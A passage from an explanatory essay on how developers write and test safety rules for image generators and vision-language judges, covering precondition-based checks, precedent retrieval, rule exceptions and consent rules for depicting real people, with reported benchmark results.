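Purpose-built test sets can also contain giveaways unrelated to safety. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) describes one in a test of whether models recognize dangerous situations. A rule based only on image size in pixels was right 82.3% of the time, which tied or beat six of seven commercial models. The two best of the smaller open models in the study weren't relying on image size, since their results barely changed once all the images were the same size. The CLUE test has no known flaw of this kind, but its violating and safe images come from different prompts,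 and only the safe prompts mention things like lakesides, hospital beds and classrooms.

The results for single rules show where the method helps. These are the accuracies of InternVL2-76B on four of them.

| Rule | Whole constitution at once | CLUE |
|---|---|---|
| Kissing with teeth exposed | 54.4% | 96.7% |
| Legs more than 90 degrees apart | 78.0% | 98.0% |
| Partly decayed bodies | 95.0% | 87.5% |
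| Fatal injuries | 100.0% | 96.3% |

CLUE gained most on rules that draw an arbitrary line, which a model could hardly infer from a general notion of harm. The simpler method did better on decayed bodies and fatal injuries. The judge even classified every fatal-injury picture correctly when the researchers gave it no rule and only asked whether the content was inappropriate for public viewing. Preconditions seem most useful when a developer wants a standard different from the one the judge already applies.

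### Rules that are too broad and too narrow

The bans on bathing and on touching in bed show how an easily checked rule can fail to match the harm it is meant to prevent. The developers presumably wanted to keep out sexual scenes, but the bathing rule also covers a shampoo advertisement and a father washing a baby, and the bed rule covers a child asleep against her grandmother. Neither rule covers a couple having sex on a sofa, and the researchers' list of safe prompts includes two people lying on grass and touching each other.

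The judge, InternVL2-76B, applied its own, quite different standard when the researchers asked it whether pictures were inappropriate for public viewing. It flagged only 30% of the bathing pictures and none of those showing two people touching on a bed. The test counts each picture it didn't flag as a mistake, though many people would probably agree with the judge.

The angle in the posture rule has the same weakness. A gymnast or a synchronized swimmer can easily exceed 90 degrees, while a pose the developers would call suggestive may stay well below it. The new wording replaces a vague description of what they cared about with a visible feature that often goes with it.

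Whether that trade is worth making depends on the product. An app for young children can ban all bathing scenes and lose little, but a general image generator with the same rule would refuse many ordinary family pictures and advertisements. A developer can find the rule's mistakes before release by collecting acceptable pictures that meet every precondition and harmful pictures that fail one. Measuring how accurately a model applies the rule won't reveal either kind of mistake.

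### A rule for the knife

The same check is possible for a rule against threatening people with a knife. An objectified version might read: "Do not show a person holding a knife that points at another person's head, neck or torso from less than an arm's length away." It splits into four preconditions:

1. A person is holding a knife.
2. Another person is visible.
3. The blade points at the other person's head, neck or torso.
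4. The tip of the blade is less than an arm's length from that person.

The rule handles the simple contrasts well. A knife raised over a watermelon and a cook slicing bread beside a guest both fail the third precondition, and a wooden spoon fails the first. But a cook who turns to a guest with the knife still in hand may well meet all four, as may a rescuer cutting someone out of a seat belt, an actor with a rubber knife, and a painting of Abraham about to sacrifice Isaac.

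Several real threats get through:

- A man raises a knife at a woman across the room, which fails the fourth precondition.
- An attacker creeps up on someone with the knife behind his back, which fails the third.
- A knife points straight at the viewer and nobody else is in the picture, which fails the second.
- Someone holds a broken bottle to another person's throat, which fails the first.

Fixing one gap in the rule tends to open another. Removing the distance limit would make the rule cover the man across the room, but also every chef who gestures with a knife in a crowded kitchen. Adding a fifth precondition, that the other person looks afraid, would exclude the cook and guest, but it would also allow a picture of someone standing over a sleeping victim. None of these changes would distinguish the thriller still from the same scene with the neighbor's face, because the four preconditions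 don't cover who the people are.

A longer chain also gives the judge more chances to miss a violation. If it answers each of the four questions correctly 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it catches $0.95^4$, or about 81%, of the pictures that break the rule. Splitting a rule helps only if the short questions are much easier than the long one.

### Keeping track of who holds what

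If a judge checks each condition separately, it can match them to different objects. Suppose it is asked whether a person is holding a knife, whether another person is visible, whether a blade points at that other person, and whether that blade is close to them. In an image where a cook slices bread and a second knife lies on the counter, pointing at a child close by, the judge could answer yes to all four questions, although nobody is threatening anyone.

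Kim, Kwack and colleagues (2026) address this in *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment* with a method called GUARDEN. A language model turns each rule into a tree of conditions combined with "and", "or" and "not". Each condition at the tips of the tree requires either an object in a certain state or two objects in a certain relation. Each condition is also tied to the object above it in the tree, so a blade, for example, has to belong to the knife that the person is holding. Detectors then find the objects, read any text and estimate depth, and fixed geometric rules determine, for example, whether one object is inside another. When the researchers removed the relations between objects, F1 fell by 30% in relative terms.

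Even this approach would be hard to apply to the knife rule, which relies on the direction of the blade to distinguish a threat from someone cutting bread. GUARDEN can use relations such as "near", "above" and "inside", but not "pointing at".

Kim and colleagues also tested CLUE on real rules, which its inventors had not done. They generated pictures of violations of the US food safety code, New York's building code, Meta's community standards and the British advertising code, basing most of them on real inspection records and rulings. For all but the Meta rules, they made the acceptable pictures by editing violating ones, for example by removing the forbidden object or replacing it with a permitted one that looks similar. Telling these pairs apart is a stricter test than telling a split from someone standing by a lake. All methods in the table use the same vision-language model, Gemma 4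 26B, and the figures are F1 scores out of 100.

| Rules | Rules given as plain text | CLUE | GUARDEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food safety | 45 | 72 | 84 |
| Construction safety | 79 | 72 | 86 |
| Meta's community standards | 27 | 58 | 69 |
| British advertising code | 57 | 44 | 75 |

CLUE was far better than plain text on two sets of rules and worse on the other two. The comparison comes from a paper proposing a rival method, so it may not show CLUE at its best. Still, it suggests that CLUE's score of 0.949 on the original test is weak evidence of how well it handles rules written by others. On a simpler outside test, with a flat list of categories and few conditions to combine, CLUE scored 70.8 and GUARDEN 71.1, so the tree seems to matter only when the rules have some structure.

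Writing conditions down also lets people find and repair the broken ones. Kim and colleagues examined the language model's errors in translating the advertising code. They traced 86% to conditions with vague words such as "large", "small" or "many". Most of the other errors they could classify were missing conditions. For a rule on undisclosed advertising, restoring one missing condition raised F1 from 1.3 to 100.

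Any translation of a principle into conditions leaves some vagueness. In 2022 the British code changed its test for gambling advertisements from whether they appeal more to children than to adults to whether they appeal strongly to children, regardless of their appeal to adults. GUARDEN translated the new rule and changed its verdict on a casino advertisement with a cartoon mascot, in line with the regulator's ruling. But the new tree still includes the condition "strong youth appeal", which no detector can measure.

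The conditions can also be kept separate from the rule that combines them. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used three vision-language models to record facts about each picture, such as whether it shows a real weapon or a medical setting, and took the majority answer. Fixed code then checked whether a given policy allowed that combination of facts. For the knife, a children's app and a tool for horror films could use the same record and reach different verdicts, and either could change its rule without examining the pictures again.

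Models given only the picture and the policy text handle policy changes poorly. Song and colleagues paired each picture with several policies, some of which allowed it and some of which did not, and scored models on whether their verdicts changed when they should. GPT-5.4 scored 45.5 out of 100, while a much smaller model they trained on matched pairs of policies scored 72.1. Exceptions and rules that modify one another make the task harder. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026) reports that models often identify the relevant evidence but fail to combine it into a justified decision.

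### Specifying by example

A developer who can't say at what point the cook becomes a threat could still sort twenty pictures of cooks into acceptable and unacceptable. Written rules can be derived from these choices, but a judge can also use the decided cases directly, much as a court uses precedents.

An early version, *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024), checks the text prompts people give to image generators. The system, built at Meta, stores 7,050 prompts, about half of them safe and half unsafe, each with an explanation that a language model wrote. For a new prompt, it finds the two most similar safe examples and the two most similar unsafe ones, and passes all four to a language model that classifies the new prompt as safe or unsafe.

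The main attraction was speed, since adding cases to the library takes minutes to hours, while retraining a model usually takes days or weeks. On a set of prompts unlike those in the library, Class-RAG at first scored 0.229 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall. After the researchers switched to a library of 1,691 cases from similar sources, it scored 0.791 without retraining.

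*Customize Multi-modal RAI Guardrails with Precedent-based predictions* (Yang, Tran and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to pictures. Each precedent contains a picture, a caption, the policy in question, the verdict and the reasons for it. A vision-language model writes the caption and the reasons. If its verdict is wrong, it looks for something it missed in the picture, rewrites the caption and tries again. The precedent enters the library only once the verdict is right. With 16 pictures for each of 11 policies, precedents raised GPT-4o's F1 from 0.584 to 0.726. The gain was largest for the policy on public and personal health (from 0.273 to 0.743), followed by illegal activity and spam.

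Part of that gain came from narrowing down which policy to check, rather than from the examples themselves. Without precedents, GPT-4o had to compare each picture with all 11 policies at once, while the retrieved cases indicated which policy was likely to matter. When the researchers gave it one policy at a time, it scored 0.712 without precedents and 0.771 with them. CLUE also asks about one rule at a time, which may provide much of the same benefit.

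Yang and colleagues compared searching for precedents by caption with searching by picture. Under the same settings, searching by picture gave an F1 about 0.04 higher, and they suggest that pictures hold details that captions leave out. Once the system had found a precedent, however, it passed the policy and the reasons to the judge in words, so the judge never compared the new picture with the precedent's picture.

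This search relies on CLIP's image encoder, so it can inherit CLIP's weaknesses. With the knife rule, for example, it might return a harmless cook in a similar kitchen as the nearest precedent to an attack in a kitchen.

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) directly compares rules with examples, using real posts with text and pictures from the social network Bluesky. Some models received the written policy in more or less detail, while others received ten earlier moderation decisions for each type of violation and ten safe posts. On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, the best model, Gemini 3.5, reached an F1 of 0.60 with the full policy and 0.59 with examples. Only about 27 of these posts were harmful, too few for that difference to be meaningful.

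Written rules and examples didn't always lead to the same mistakes. Detailed written rules roughly halved the number of posts that models flagged, compared with short definitions. Examples made Gemma 4 stricter than the full policy did, raising its recall from 0.67 to 0.92 and lowering its precision from 0.42 to 0.31. With examples, Gemma 4 also ran more than six times slower and the commercial models cost about three times as much, because a model has to process all the example posts each time.

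Typical cases of each violation worked best as examples. The cases most similar to the post under review worked much worse, because they led the models to flag too much. One likely reason is that nearly all the retrieved cases were violations, so even a harmless post appeared alongside dozens of similar-looking violations. Class-RAG avoids this by always retrieving as many safe cases as unsafe ones.

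### What examples add and what they hide

Examples convey degree well. A row of pictures can show how much blood is too much, or how close a knife may come, without anyone choosing a number. The pictures can also contain features that the developer responded to but never thought to mention, such as the cook's expression.

An example doesn't show which of its features matter. In a set of threatening pictures, the knife may be higher, the room darker and the guest closer than in the acceptable ones, so a judge could learn to look for dark rooms. Pairs of pictures that differ in only one respect reduce this risk, but a developer who knows which feature to vary is already close to having a written rule.

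Examples also make verdicts harder to explain. With preconditions, a company can tell a user which condition the picture met, and the user can dispute that point. If the company uses precedents instead, it can show the most similar case, but a similarity score doesn't show what the two pictures have in common. Class-RAG trains its model to cite cases and give reasons after its answer, but to save time the running system produces only the first word, the verdict.

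People can read 14 rules in a few minutes, but hardly anyone will look through 7,050 cases. If moderators can add cases within minutes, the standard can change while the published policy stays the same. Using past decisions as cases also carries over any mistakes in them. Majumdar and colleagues took their example violations from Bluesky's own moderation. When they reviewed 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labeled, they judged about 16% acceptable.

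Kim and colleagues warn that explicit rules also show people where the gaps are. A user who knows that the limit is 90 degrees can ask for 80. Adding precedents to their written rules raised F1 by 0.8 to 2.4 points, with the largest gain in advertising, where more depends on judgment. For the knife rule, a developer could keep the four preconditions and add pictures that have already been judged to the third one only, since whether a blade points at someone is easier to show than to define.

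## Handling exceptions, purpose and missing context

The four conditions of the knife rule can't distinguish an actor with a rubber knife from a real attacker. Companies handle such cases with exceptions and rules that make other rules stricter or looser. Under Meta's *Violent and Graphic Content* standard, which applies to Facebook, a picture of a person's exposed organs can lead to three outcomes.

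| What the post shows | What Meta does |
|---|---|
| Video of a real person outside a medical setting | Removes it |
| Video of a real person in a medical setting | Adds a warning screen and shows it only to adults |
| Still image of a real person | Adds a warning screen and shows it only to adults |
| Any picture of a fictional person | Shows it only to adults |

Meta also considers captions. It removes remarks that take pleasure in a person's suffering if the picture requires a warning screen, with exceptions for pictures of self-defense and medical treatment. A judge that recognized exposed organs perfectly would still have to account for how these rules interact.

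### Rules that change other rules

*RuleSafe-VL*, a May 2026 test by researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, represents a content policy as a graph. Each point is a rule, and each line shows one of four ways that one rule can affect another. There are three types of rule. A *content rule* concerns what the picture and its text show, such as a severe wound. A *context rule* concerns the setting in which people see it, such as a website for children. A *justification rule* concerns the purpose, such as reporting news or warning others.

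| Relation | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Override | One rule cancels the usual effect of another | A ban on showing sexual violence doesn't apply to someone who shares the picture to condemn it |
| Threshold | One rule makes another stricter or looser | A wound that is acceptable for adults is too graphic for children |
| Gating | One rule applies only if another is met | A gleeful caption counts only if the picture needs a warning screen |
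| Independent | Both rules can apply, and neither changes the other | A ban on nudity and a ban on gore |

A small graph could contain a content rule against graphic injuries, a justification rule for news reporting and a context rule for child audiences, with two connections:

- news reporting overrides the ban on graphic injuries;
- a child audience lowers the threshold at which an injury counts as too graphic.

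Under this graph, a newspaper for adults may print a photograph of a bombing victim, but a page of jokes may not. On a children's news site, the two connections conflict, and the graph doesn't show which takes priority. The writer has to add a third connection, perhaps that a child audience also limits the news exception.

Meta's *Our approach to newsworthy content* describes a similar conflict. News outlets had shared a video with a slur audible in the background. Meta allowed the video for its news value, but added a warning screen and limited it to adults because it also included graphic content. The exception lifted the ban on the slur but kept the limits on graphic content.

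In the policies behind *RuleSafe-VL*, 30 of the 31 overrides are cases where a justification, such as a good purpose, overrides a content rule. In 18 of the 24 threshold relations, the context changes how strict a content rule is. The writer of a constitution can therefore ask, for every content rule, which purposes justify an exception and which audiences need a stricter version.

Some information is always missing, but a case is *decidable* if the known facts allow only one outcome. It is *underdetermined* if the outcome depends on a fact the judge does not have. The photograph of the bombing victim is underdetermined without a caption or any information about the audience. A photograph of a bandaged arm is decidable without either, because it shows no graphic injury and neither missing fact could change the outcome.

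### What counts as evidence for an exception

A writer also has to decide how a judge can tell that an exception applies. Under YouTube's *Violent or graphic content policies*, footage of people injured in a road accident may come down, but it can stay up with an age limit if news coverage explains it. Educational videos with graphic violence must include the explanation in the images or sound, and a title or description isn't enough. YouTube's guide to exceptions explains that viewers are most likely to notice context there, even when another website embeds the video. The guide also lists content that may stay banned whatever the context, including the act of decapitation and footage that a killer filmed during an attack.

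Policies for image generators tend to be vaguer. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) ends its list of bans by allowing exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic considerations, or where the public benefit is much larger than the harm. Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* prohibit gratuitous violence "whether real or fictional", then add that context matters. Neither document specifies which ban an artistic purpose lifts, how far, or on what evidence. That leaves people room to decide sensibly, but a judge given only these sentences would have to invent the rest of the graph.

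Leaving exceptions to case-by-case discretion also works badly at scale. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, examined the company's exception for newsworthy posts. Meta documented 17 uses of the exception under its graphic content rules in the year before March 2022, and it removed 90.7 million pieces of content under those rules in the first three quarters of 2021. The periods differ, but the Board reasonably concluded that the exception was not an effective way to allow such content at scale.

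### Can a judge follow the graph?

*RuleSafe-VL* starts from 186 statements in the public policies of platforms including Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok. It drops those that no one could check against a picture, merges duplicates and splits the remaining 24 into 93 rules with 92 relations. The rules cover nudity, dangerous behavior and graphic injury. The test has 2,166 cases, each a picture with a text, and 1,248 of them are deliberately underdetermined. Ten vision-language models took the test, and two human experts answered the same questions on a sample of 450 cases.

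| Question | Best model | Its score | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which rules apply to this case? | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.3 | 91.2 |
| How do the rules relate to one another? | Gemini 3.1 | 64.8 | 86.7 |
| Is there enough evidence to decide? | Qwen3-VL-4B | 64.5 | 88.9 |
| What is the verdict in a given context? | Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.1 | 91.5 |
| Is the verdict right in every context supplied? | Qwen3-VL-8B | 35.4 | 84.2 |

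The first four rows are macro-F1 scores out of 100, and the last is the percentage of cases.

LLaVAGuard-7B, a model trained for safety checks, was the best at recognizing when a content rule applied, with a score of 83.7. On questions about relations between rules it scored 4.7, while a general model of the same size scored 25.6. It scored zero on overrides, thresholds and independent rules. These results show that a model can be excellent at spotting gore but unable to work out when gore is acceptable. They don't show how often LLaVAGuard would misjudge a real news photograph, because the relation questions contained only policy text.

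A developer that writes its own constitution can avoid part of this weakness by stating the relations itself. A model has to reconstruct them only if it receives the policy as ordinary prose. Ninety-two relations are few enough for people to check by hand.

However, stating the relations helped surprisingly little with the next step, judging whether the evidence was sufficient. When the models were given the separate rules and their relations, their scores rose by at most 5.5 points, and GPT-5.4 lost almost four. Telling the models to consider the conditions and their interactions didn't reliably help either, and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 4.4 points.

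The models erred in opposite directions. The ranges below cover the three policy areas.

| Model | Decidable cases it recognized | Underdetermined cases it recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 | 90–92% | 4–13% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78–83% | 14–34% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76–79% | 33–54% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 39–62% | 72–82% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 17–47% | 88–94% |

A service that relied on Gemini 3.1 to detect missing facts would hardly ever detect any. One that relied on InternVL3.5-8B would ask users unnecessary questions about most of the clear cases. The instructions may have contributed to the forced decisions, since they included a warning not to call a case underdetermined just because some information could theoretically be missing. But every model received that warning, and some still labeled clear cases underdetermined.

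Fixed code might do this step better. Song and colleagues used code to combine facts about a picture into a verdict. If the judge could mark each fact as true, false or unknown, the code could try both values for every unknown fact and treat the case as decidable if the verdict never changes. *RuleSafe-VL* didn't test this arrangement, which would still fail if the judge guessed a fact instead of marking it unknown.

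The last part of the test supplied the missing context, which was the audience (general or children) and the purpose (medical, educational, public safety or none of these). Many models gave the same verdict regardless of this context. Qwen2.5-VL-3B was the extreme case. It rejected every unacceptable combination of picture and context but accepted only 2.3% of the acceptable ones, so it would have scored perfectly on a test made up entirely of violations. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were more balanced but still accepted only 59% and 63% of the acceptable combinations. Public safety cases, in which a picture is meant to warn people about a danger, were especially hard. The three commercial models judged 38% to 52% of them correctly.

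Exceptions cause trouble even in text alone. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on written conversations with a chatbot, using policies of about 20 rules each. A model had to name exactly the rules that the conversation violated. The best model, GPT-5.5, did this 54.0% of the time when the rules were separate and 35.3% after the researchers added exceptions and conditional requirements, though longer policies may account for part of that drop. When the researchers rewrote the policies around invented concepts, so that a model couldn't rely on familiar ideas of safety, the figure was 12.9%.

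Zhang and colleagues give an example of how an exception can also impose a duty. A user with a looming deadline is compiling data about a named person. The deadline triggers an exception that waives an ordinary rule but also requires the chatbot to tell the user to stop until lawyers approve the work. A model that applies only the waiver will classify the conversation as acceptable.

The results of *RuleSafe-VL* apply only partly to image generators. The researchers paired texts with pictures taken mostly from existing datasets, so the models never judged a request for a new picture. The purposes supplied in its last part don't include art or fiction, which are among the most common reasons for asking a generator for a violent scene. The researchers also removed 86 cases on which their experts could find no stable answer, so the remaining cases are clearer than those in everyday moderation.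 Newer models may also do better than those of spring 2026.

### What a generator can know

A moderator judges a finished post, with its caption and the account behind it, but the system judging a request to an image generator has to decide before anyone has used the image. It has the request and perhaps an uploaded picture and the earlier conversation. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) says that OpenAI trained the monitor in its current system to reason about the intent behind a prompt as well as about content policies. That monitor can consider a stated purpose but can't check whether it is real, and even an honest user may later post the picture somewhere else.

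YouTube's requirement that context appear in the video itself suggests a partial solution. If a user writes "for a school lesson on first aid", that sentence is lost once the picture leaves the service. But a labeled diagram of how to stop bleeding shows its purpose to anyone who finds it, at least until someone crops the labels. A writer can therefore base an exception on something in the picture whenever possible, and rely on the user's word only when a false claim would do little damage.

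### Refusing, asking, labeling and softening

When the outcome depends on a missing fact, a constitution can have the system refuse, ask the user, make the picture with a label, or make a less realistic or less graphic version.

Refusal is the safest choice for harms so severe that a single mistake is unacceptable, and it needs no judgment about the user. But it also turns away everyone with a good reason to ask. Joanne Jang, who led work on model behavior at OpenAI, made this case in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025), when the company moved away from blanket refusals. She argued that people who write policies easily imagine the worst use of a picture but rarely count the useful pictures that never get made. She said earlier refusals of requests such as "make this person heavier" had implied that being heavy was offensive. OpenAI also decided not to ban swastikas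 completely, since they appear in educational and cultural settings, but chose stricter protections wherever minors were involved.

Asking the user for missing context makes sense if an honest answer would change the image. "Is this for children or adults?" helps the system decide how much blood to show, and few people have a reason to lie about it. "Do you intend to threaten anyone with this?" is useless because the people it is meant to stop will answer no. Questions also slow people down, and when software requests images automatically, there may be nobody to reply. The test results point to another practical problem. A judge that rarely detects missing facts will rarely ask about them, and one that gives the same verdict in every context won't use the answer.

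Labels help against deception. ChatGPT Images 2.5 attaches C2PA metadata, a standard record of where a file came from, and an invisible watermark called SynthID. Both can help show that a picture of a stabbing is not a photograph of a real event, although OpenAI acknowledges that there is no single solution to tracing a picture's origin. But a detectable watermark doesn't make a gory picture less upsetting to a child who comes across it, and a labeled threat is still a threat. Warning screens and age limits would help the child, but a generator's maker can't impose them on other websites.

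The system can soften an image by drawing the same scene in a less realistic style, or by keeping the style and removing the worst details. Platform rules give some support to changing the style. Meta's adults-only limit on pictures of a knife piercing a fictional person's skin applies only if they are photorealistic, and YouTube is more likely to put an age limit on dramatized violence with human actors than on animation. A drawing is harder to mistake for a real event, but it can still be cruel or frightening. Meta shows fictional throat-slitting only to adults, whatever the style.

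Researchers have built systems that remove unsafe details. In *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* (2025), a model examines both the prompt and the resulting picture. It keeps the prompt if both are safe and rewrites it if the picture is unsafe, preserving as much of the creative intent as it can. *SafeGuider* (2025) steers generation towards a safe picture where other filters return a black one, and reports removing harmful content in 93% to 96% of tests on several unsafe themes. That figure doesn't show whether the milder pictures are still useful. For example, a surgeon who needs a picture of an open wound for a lecture can't use one of a clean bandage.

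Some subjects are also easier to soften than others. OpenAI tested its system with prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. With the main model, 83% of the prompts for violence and gore produced an acceptable picture and 16% were blocked. For sexual content, the figures were 10% and 89%. The system card doesn't explain the difference, but a fight scene without blood is still a fight scene, while a milder version of pornography wouldn't give the user what they asked for.

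A system should tell users about anything it leaves out. Otherwise they can't correct a wrong guess about their purpose, and they may assume the milder picture is the best the generator can do.

### The knife on a theater poster

Suppose a user writes: "Make a photorealistic poster for our production of a thriller. A man raises a kitchen knife at a frightened woman." The knife rule bans this scene if the knife is close enough. A justification rule for fiction would override the ban, but a poster is also an advertisement. Its public setting calls for a stricter standard than its artistic purpose alone would, because people who never chose to see the play will walk past it with their children.

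Whether an image is allowed can depend on where it appears. Meta's rules for advertisers, also titled *Violent and Graphic Content*, ban shocking or gruesome imagery and any content the company considers sensitive. A poster with the blade in the woman's skin would probably break these rules, even though the same picture could appear in an ordinary post for adults.

The judge doesn't know whether the play exists, but that hardly matters here. Someone who lied about the play would get a picture of two invented people and a knife, much like a still from any thriller. Refusing would deprive a real theater of its poster and prevent very little harm. Asking for proof would be just as pointless, but the judge could ask for the title, the dates and where the poster will hang, as a human designer would.

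For this case, a principle that adapts to the request could read: "A picture may show one person threatening another with a knife if it is clearly a scene from a work of fiction or an advertisement for one. An advertisement must include the work's title. If the audience is unknown, show no wounds and no blade touching skin, and tell the user about this limit."

| Request | What the system does |
|---|---|
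| Raised knife, no wound, title supplied | Makes the poster |
| Raised knife, no wound, no title | Asks for the title |
| Blade cutting the woman's skin, no information about the audience | Makes a version without the wound and explains why |
| Blade cutting the woman's skin, for a street poster | Makes a version without the wound, or offers a shadow on a wall |
| Any of these, with an uploaded photograph of the man | Also needs to know who he is and whether he agreed |

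The principle doesn't require a less realistic style, because viewers can already tell from the title that the scene is fiction. The system can still offer a painted poster, which many theaters would be happy with. A user could crop out the title and send the rest to somebody as a threat, but because both faces are invented, the image would be no more useful for that than a picture from a film. The remaining risk seems small enough to accept.

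## Writing rules about real people

If the theater uploads a photograph of its leading man, the poster needs another kind of rule. An image generator can't tell from the photograph alone whether it is following "Do not show a real person without their permission," even though that rule is short and clear. The photograph looks the same whether the man is an actor who signed a contract last week or a neighbor who knows nothing about the play.

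A judge applying this rule has to answer five questions.

| Question | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|
| Is this a real person? | Usually an uploaded photograph or a name in the request, since an invented face can look just as real |
| Who is it? | A name, or a match between the face and a stored picture |
| Did they agree? | A record of consent |
| To what use? | The terms of that record and the user's plans |
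| Would viewers take the scene as real? | Mostly the picture, partly the caption and the place where people see it |

Without a consent record, there isn't enough information to decide the case. Even whether the image shows a real person can't be fully settled, because a face the generator invented may happen to resemble someone living, and only a database of everyone's face could rule that out.

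A judge could answer the second question by recognizing faces, but developers have reasons to prevent this. When OpenAI added image input to GPT-4 in 2023, it trained the model to refuse most requests to identify people from photographs. A model that recognizes faces could help a stalker identify a stranger from a photo taken on a train. Misidentifying someone can do as much damage. The American Prospect (2026) describes activists who shared pictures of masked immigration officers after AI had "unmasked" them. AI tends to invent the features it can't see, so a face search on such a picture could lead to someone with no connection to the agency.

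Comparing one face with one stored picture is less intrusive because the service never has to identify a stranger. It can check whether the man in an upload is the account holder, who supplied a picture for that purpose, and get only a yes or no.

### Refusing named people

In August 2024, OpenAI still prohibited pictures of public figures, including candidates and celebrities (Michigan Public, 2024). The company rejected more than 250,000 requests for pictures of the two main US presidential tickets in the month before that year's election (Greene et al., 2025).

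Greene and his co-authors sent the same requests to three services around the election. One did nothing, one blocked prompts by name, and the third rewrote prompts to leave out named politicians, according to Princeton SPIA, Princeton's school of public affairs. Stability AI, which did the blocking, allowed almost all the requests until two weeks before the election. It then refused almost every request involving one of the presidential tickets, although its published policy hadn't clearly changed. A user who relied on the policy couldn't have predicted either outcome.

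A list of names is easy to check and needs no vision-language model. But it leaves out private people, such as a user's neighbor, and it may prevent a private person who shares a senator's name from getting a picture of himself. A name filter also doesn't block fake scenes with anonymous people. When NPR tested X's image generator in August 2024, the generator produced images of ballot drop boxes being stuffed, as well as images of Donald Trump and Kamala Harris holding guns. Earlier that year, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024) tried 40 election prompts on four generators, including the one in ChatGPT Plus, and got disinformation in 41% of cases.

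### Opting out

OpenAI dropped its general ban on images of public figures in 2025, when it released a new image generator in ChatGPT. Those who didn't want to be depicted had to fill out a form to opt out. OpenAI's Joanne Jang argued against blanket refusals, whether for public figures, insults or swastikas, and wrote that "AI lab employees should not be the arbiters" of what people may create.

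*Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025) reports an October 2025 test in which Tow Center researchers asked each of six generators to show 15 politicians, technology leaders and other public figures at a protest. ChatGPT drew about half of them. Meta AI declined only Taylor Swift, and xAI's Grok refused nobody. Google's Gemini had been among the strictest until an update that month, after which it drew Joe Biden, Donald Trump, Elon Musk, Swift and Andrew Cuomo.

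Grok and Meta AI also generated pictures meant to show Zohran Mamdani, then a candidate for mayor of New York, but the man in them didn't look like him. A check that only compared faces would have allowed these pictures. A reader who knew Mamdani only by name could still have believed a caption that identified the man as him, so the name in the request can matter even when the picture doesn't look like the person.

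An opt-out suits satire, because a cartoonist doesn't need the target's approval. But it requires the people in the pictures to learn that the opt-out form exists and to find the equivalent at every other company. This is harder for a private person, who doesn't have a senator's staff and may not be covered by a form for public figures.

### Opting in with Sora 2

OpenAI reversed the default for its video generator Sora 2 on September 30, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the service blocked videos of real people unless they had agreed through cameo, a feature that lets users record their own likeness and control its use. At launch, OpenAI also restricted uploads of pictures of photorealistic people, and text prompts couldn't produce public figures. The company said it treated Sora differently from ChatGPT because of the realism of Sora's video and sound.

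A cameo gives the system a record of consent, but it is a weaker guide to which uses the person would accept, because people who let others use their face can hardly foresee every scene. OpenAI therefore added classifiers against nudity, graphic violence and some kinds of fraud in videos of real people. It conceded that some misuse depends on context and would "require additional information to be appropriately evaluated". For those cases it relied on user reports, human review and penalties after the fact.

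The company tested these safeguards with prompts from people trying to get forbidden videos. For sexual content that used someone's likeness, the system caught 98.4% of the unsafe videos and passed 97.6% of the harmless ones. Without a likeness, the figures were 96.0% and 96.2%. These high scores measure how well the system recognized sexual content, not how often it recognized a real person who had never agreed, which is the harder part of a consent rule. CJR notes that the detection company Reality Defender made deepfakes on Sora within a day of the app's release, although the Tow Center's own requests failed unless they tagged a cameo.

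Requiring people to opt in before they can be depicted protects a private neighbor better than the other rules do, but it also blocks many legitimate images of public figures. A dead president can't record a cameo for a history lesson, and a living president has no reason to record one for his critics to use.

### Permission by default

Meta tried the opposite default in July 2026. Its image generator, Muse Image, let users mention any public Instagram account and get AI pictures of the person behind it. On July 8 the talent agency CAA objected on behalf of its clients, demanding "clear, documented consent" before any third party uses a person's name, likeness, voice or creative work (Ray, 2026, *CAA Calls on Meta to Tighten Muse AI Likeness Protections*). Meta had switched the feature off by July 11 (Moon, 2026, *Meta deactivates feature that let you generate AI images*).

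Making an account public lets strangers look at its photographs, but the feature treated it as permission to put the account's owner in new ones. Her friends and children may also appear in the photographs, and they may have had no say in the account's settings. But CAA's demand is too broad for a general principle. Taken literally, it would require a newspaper cartoonist to get a prime minister's signed consent before drawing him.

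| Default rule | Dated example | What happens to someone who does nothing | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse public figures | OpenAI, August 2024 | Famous people are protected, the neighbor isn't | Stops satire and history along with deception |
| Allow until they opt out | ChatGPT, 2025 | Others may make pictures of them | The people shown have to do the work |
| Refuse until they opt in | Sora 2, September 2025 | The system should block videos of them | Critics need their target's approval |
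| Allow if the account is public | Muse Image, July 2026 | Others may make pictures of them | Publishing a photograph isn't consent to new ones |

### Scenes that viewers would believe

Asking whether someone consented won't identify every harmful fake photograph. A picture of an invented election worker stuffing ballots into a drop box can convince people that someone stole an election, but it would pass all four rules because it uses nobody's likeness.

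The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested six image generators on such scenes in the spring of 2026 and again in October. Its researchers chose themes that recur at every US election. The pictures included a person pushing a stack of mail ballots into a drop box, a fictitious raid on a voter registration drive, and a government memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. All six generators produced fake election material in the spring.

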